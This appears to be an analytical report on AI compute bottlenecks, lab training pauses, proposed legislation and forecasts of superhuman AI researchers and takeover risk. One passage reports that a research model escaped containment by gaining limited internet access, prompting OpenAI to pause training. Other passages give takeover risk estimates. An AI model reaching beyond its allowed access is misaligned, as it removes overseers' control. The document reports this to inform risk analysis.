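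Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back data center construction. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

Under the IEA's projection, AI computing could keep growing, but probably more slowly. If AI facilities used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, their electricity use would grow by about 37% a year until 2030. If chips also became 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, AI computing would grow about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now.

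### Why computing growth should slow around 2030

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the economy. That can't continue indefinitely, and when it ends, computing power will grow mainly because chips get cheaper. If spending grows by a factor of 1.8 a year and the amount of computing sold grows by a factor of 2.5, cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 1.4. This estimate is crude because the spending also covers buildings and other equipment.

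Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use a thousand times as much computing as the largest models at the time of its forecast. That increase would take five years if computing quadrupled each year, but about 20 if it grew by 40% a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, similarly concludes that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050.

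Growth in training compute may start to slow earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing such large bills will build in smaller steps and wait to see the returns, and that larger projects take longer to produce anything they can sell. Longer training runs have also provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the trend will reach this limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, the same increase in training compute would then take one and a half times as long.

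These arguments suggest that AI will either transform the economy by about 2030, and so pay for its own further growth, or improve more slowly afterwards. There is also a middle possibility, since AI that earned a trillion dollars a year could support spending somewhat above today's level without transforming the economy. The arguments still imply that the next few years are unusually important, because a given amount of progress will take longer once spending levels off.

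Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who expect very fast progress, wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026 that they expected slower growth in training compute and the human research workforce to slow AI progress. That forecast doesn't count any help from automated research.

### Better algorithms instead of more hardware

The usual reply is that AI can find better algorithms fast enough to make up for the missing chips. The earlier estimate for OpenAI was that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year. If computing also grew 2.5 times a year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times. If computing grew only 1.4 times a year, algorithms would have to make training 5.4 times as efficient each year to keep up, so efficiency would have to double about one and a half times as often. Cotra inferred from METR's assessment that Anthropic's algorithms were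 already improving two to three times as fast as before.

That reply works only if algorithms can keep improving without a matching increase in chips for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume they can't. In their model, investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress, so time horizons grow in proportion to computing. Using OpenAI's own projection of its computing, they find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

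The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working month in July 2028, as calculated earlier, and a working year (2,000 hours) by October 2029. If computing growth fell from 2.5 to 1.4 times a year in January 2029, each doubling would take about 11 months. That would be too late to affect the month-long horizon, but it would delay the year-long one to about January 2031.

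The seven-year delay shows how much a shortage of computing would delay progress if there were no software-driven intelligence explosion. The model assumes there won't be one, so the delay isn't evidence against it. The AI Futures Project has become slightly more sceptical of such an explosion. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting model to reflect that a company has to train an AI model to benefit from better software, and this made very fast accelerations less likely.

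### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to slow down in 2026, although no shortage forced them to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the first slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned run on hold, according to a statement quoted by Constellation Research, while smaller runs continued.

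A wider pause began after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after adding safeguards and cutting off internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Yet by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the pauses had little visible effect on the company's progress.

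On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said no incident had prompted the decision and called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

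The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing models can keep testing ideas and improving finished models, and the run that starts in January can use everything they learn. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers had it arrived six weeks sooner. If it would have made research 6% faster than the current model does, going without it for 42 days would set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days.

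Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the accumulated but unused progress an overhang, which lets a company catch up quickly if it later lifts or breaks its limit. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If instead the dangerous abilities can come only from the next pretraining run, the delay at Anthropic could be much closer to six weeks.

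Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period has more effect than delaying a single run because it applies to every new model. The table gives results from the AI Futures Project's model, including one that Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

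| Slowdown | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Even the longer wait gives people only a few more months, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". The estimates all come from one model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which would directly slow the search for better algorithms.

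### Legislation in Washington and Beijing

Voluntary slowdowns are hard to sustain because a company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. Agreeing to slow down together also carries legal risk, and TechSpot reports that the industry's calls for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A law requiring a slowdown would remove both problems within the country that passed it.

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. In November Casar called a narrower ban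 on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. A full ban therefore looks unlikely soon. Requirements for testing and outside evaluators, which would slow companies much less than a ban, have better prospects. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) supports them and notes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps on evaluators.

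Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills on chip controls, which could slow China and give American companies more time. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States and China would probably need an agreement.

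China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Safety standards would not pause AI development, and a government that fears an intelligence explosion may also fear letting a rival have one first. But the essay weakens the argument that China's leaders would never take the danger seriously enough to negotiate.

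### Which obstacles would count against the claim

The short timeline would be wrong if a lasting shortage of memory or electricity slowed AI progress, or if AI stopped improving while computing power kept growing. In either case, AI could still displace human control more slowly, over several decades.

A retreat by investors is harder to classify. If customers stopped paying because agents could not do the work AI companies had promised, that would be direct evidence against a rapid takeover of the economy. If a banking crisis cut off lending while customers still wanted more AI than companies could supply, progress would slow for reasons largely unrelated to what AI can do. Revenue from existing customers would help distinguish the two cases.

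A ban or an agreed pause would postpone the outcome only while it lasted. A delay of 126 days would not affect a claim about years rather than decades. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would affect it, although the group thinks people can slow its development but not prevent it. Fourteen years might also change the outcome itself, if researchers used them to find reliable ways of keeping AI under human control.

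## Forecasts, expert surveys and their track record

In 2026 several forecasters moved their estimates of when AI would overtake people much earlier. By November everyone forecasting at the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Others who read the same evidence put the chance of a 2027 arrival below one half. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 had pointed to 2047 for machines that beat people at every task.

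### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave the event an even chance) were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. For example, if someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to each year after that, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028, and his co-authors' medians as the later 2020s or early 2030s.

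The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Its milestone for coding is the automated coder, which a company has when it would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is easier to reach than a SAR, because people could still choose the experiments.

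In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The table gives each forecaster's median for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | no forecast | no forecast | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

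Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give two main reasons for the April change. METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, so Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks that AI must complete 80% of the time before it could replace engineers, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, from the forecast without any new measurement of how fast AI is improving.

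By August the group preferred a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 is no help at all, so the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these would take 21 months, so uplift would reach the target in May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.3, as OpenAI's survey of its researchers implied, the date would be February 2029. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, it would be November 2027. The forecasters combined this method with two others, based on time horizons and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which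 encouraged Kokotajlo, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

### The November revision

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group revised all its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was under 4%. All the forecasters now thought a SAR likely in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for the easier coding milestone had been January 2030, so his expected timeline shortened by more than two years in three months.

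| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The research taste method extends the recent pace of AI progress linearly until AI's taste is good enough for a SAR. It gives two dates, July and September, one based on the forecasters' best guesses and the other allowing for uncertainty. Both assume no further speed-up from automation. On the index used by the index method, each new point seems to speed up research by a larger factor than the last, and the method assumes that this factor will keep growing at the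 same rate. A sixth method, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

The earliest date comes from running the full model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September. The dates are later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

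This filtering has a serious weakness, because the runs it keeps come from the unlikely end of a model that had just failed a test. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model, and thought that if the model was wrong, an estimate like METR's had a 25% chance. A result to which the model gave 4% should reduce that confidence to about 39%:

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

The mismatch could mean the model was too conservative, as the group believes, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion about which ones mattered. If Karthik Tadepalli is right that extra computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the filter kept the wrong runs.

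The group changed its assessment of its original scenario, *AI 2027*, just as abruptly. In August it judged that AI's help to researchers was well behind what the scenario had predicted, but in November it concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it.

### Why other forecasters disagree

Patel (2026) interviews Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly headed AI safety at a US government institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of controlling it. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could reach that level, so he does not expect a lack of real-world experience to hold AI back for long.

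Christiano also puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at roughly 10%. That figure takes some precautions into account, and he thinks the risk would be significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed without them.

Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and he still does not think a system like GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. His forecast therefore depends on AI research producing abilities that current models lack.

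Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious because, when growth is exponential, small errors in the estimated acceleration produce large errors in the date. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

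Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is the most sceptical of these forecasters. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted in late November, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, better software alone would compress roughly a decade of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree about whether automated researchers could keep making large gains with a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in that.

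Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which is later than the others expect but only 14 years away. He puts the chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. The two men agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% matters less than it seems, because either probability is high enough to require a plan.

### How the question changes the answer

People who expect AI to take decades often cite surveys of researchers. The largest, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without disruption. Their combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

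*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that other participants answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. Together, they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two predictions make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task could also do every occupation. Respondents asked about tasks may have thought of separate exercises, while those asked about occupations may have thought of everything a nurse or a judge does.

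Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to economics in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They describe full automation as requiring deployment as well as ability. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, which is a question about ability. Language models drafted most of the review, and people directed and checked the work. The review's broader warning about wording still holds, since it reports that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

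Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

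That difference could mean that company researchers know more, or that people who expect an intelligence explosion are more likely to join AI companies. We can't tell which from this sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and only one in seven took part. The interviews help explain why researchers disagree, but they are weak evidence of how many hold each view.

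### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that compares predictions by AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table combines some of Todd's results with the AI Futures Project's own grades.

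| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters | 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July |
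| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on a software repair test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | Leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. If that ratio also held over longer periods, OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would imply that one arrives between then and about September 2030.

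Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. The researchers' forecast of 2054 is later than the 2047 the earlier survey gave for machines beating people at every task, including mathematics. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

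Scores taken in October somewhat exaggerate how much the forecasters underestimated progress. AI can pass the level forecast for December as early as July, which shows that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that a December forecast was too fast until December has passed. This doesn't explain all of the misses, because AI beat several predictions for the end of 2026 a year early. Todd thinks the main mistake in early 2025 was to expect that the faster progress of 2024 wouldn't last.

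Most of the same forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now, even though they underestimated what the models could do.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors made their scenario specific so that they could check it later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on its numerical predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario expected. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

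At a slower pace, the scenario's acceleration would start later and last longer. In the scenario, it runs through 2027, from 21 months after publication to about 32. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and end in May 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028.

These percentages depend on how the graders combined predictions about very different measures. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind, rising 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points by mid-2025. Time horizons were either on pace or a third too slow, because the group's published graph contained an error and did not match its model. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published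 their data so that others could check it.

AI's effect on the speed of research matters more for the intelligence explosion than a company's share price does, and in August it was one of the areas where reality lagged furthest behind the forecast. The overall average of 75% hid this, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the effect at the time. METR's report would then have badly surprised anyone who had looked only at research speed.

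Longer-range forecasts of an intelligence explosion have been too early, whereas recent forecasts of benchmarks have underestimated progress. Good's date of the end of the twentieth century and Vinge's first date of 2023 have both passed, although Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not. Forecasters have been much better at predicting steady improvement than the date when it will become explosive.

Political predictions have been weaker too. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves, then agents, and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs, but neither happened as he had described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek,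 Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

This weakness matters more for forecasts of the end of the human-led era than for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because trend lines do not predict how courts, voters and governments will behave. The AI Futures Project's model does not include the political response.

### Shared evidence and predictable updates

Many of the recent forecasts rely on the same few observations. Most of the AI Futures Project's November methods use METR's estimates or figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent results. If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI's help, or METR misjudged how much of the acceleration AI caused, several dates in the table would all move later.

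Forecasters also influence one another. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Christiano's interview added to his reasons for expecting transformative change within months rather than years. Readers who treat Christiano and Häggström as independent sources therefore count some of the evidence twice, even though it is sensible to learn from a well-informed expert.

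Sarma and colleagues find it more persuasive that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are less alike, though the people who use them still read much of the same news. The review also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

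AI companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that transformative AI is close. Kokotajlo and colleagues still give some weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon. They reason that if nobody at the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so some researchers' belief that it is possible must be slight evidence for it. The argument is sound but justifies only a small increase in the estimated probability, since every large company probably employs a few optimists.

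Another possible bias is that people react more readily to evidence for short timelines. A forecaster who expects next month's news to raise a probability from 40% to 50% should already have moved to 50%. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November, when people changed their forecasts after METR confirmed much of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. On this view, most of that sudden shift should have happened earlier.

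The AI Futures Project has at least revised its forecasts in both directions, towards later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026. So has Ryan Greenblatt, who had thought an eight-hour time horizon possible by August 2025. When GPT-5's turned out to be little more than two hours, he concluded that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate "but not much faster". Forecasters who revise in both directions can still overreact each time, and a date that shifts by years with each new piece of evidence is a poor basis for plans.

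Few forecasts of the milestones themselves have come due, so nobody knows how often events that these forecasters call 50% likely actually happen. Some will come due in 2027, when Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right and no SAR has appeared by December, that would support his view that progress will be fast but not explosive. The AI Futures Project could attribute a missed forecast to a deliberate slowdown, but only a slowdown much larger than Anthropic's six-week training delay would explain the miss.
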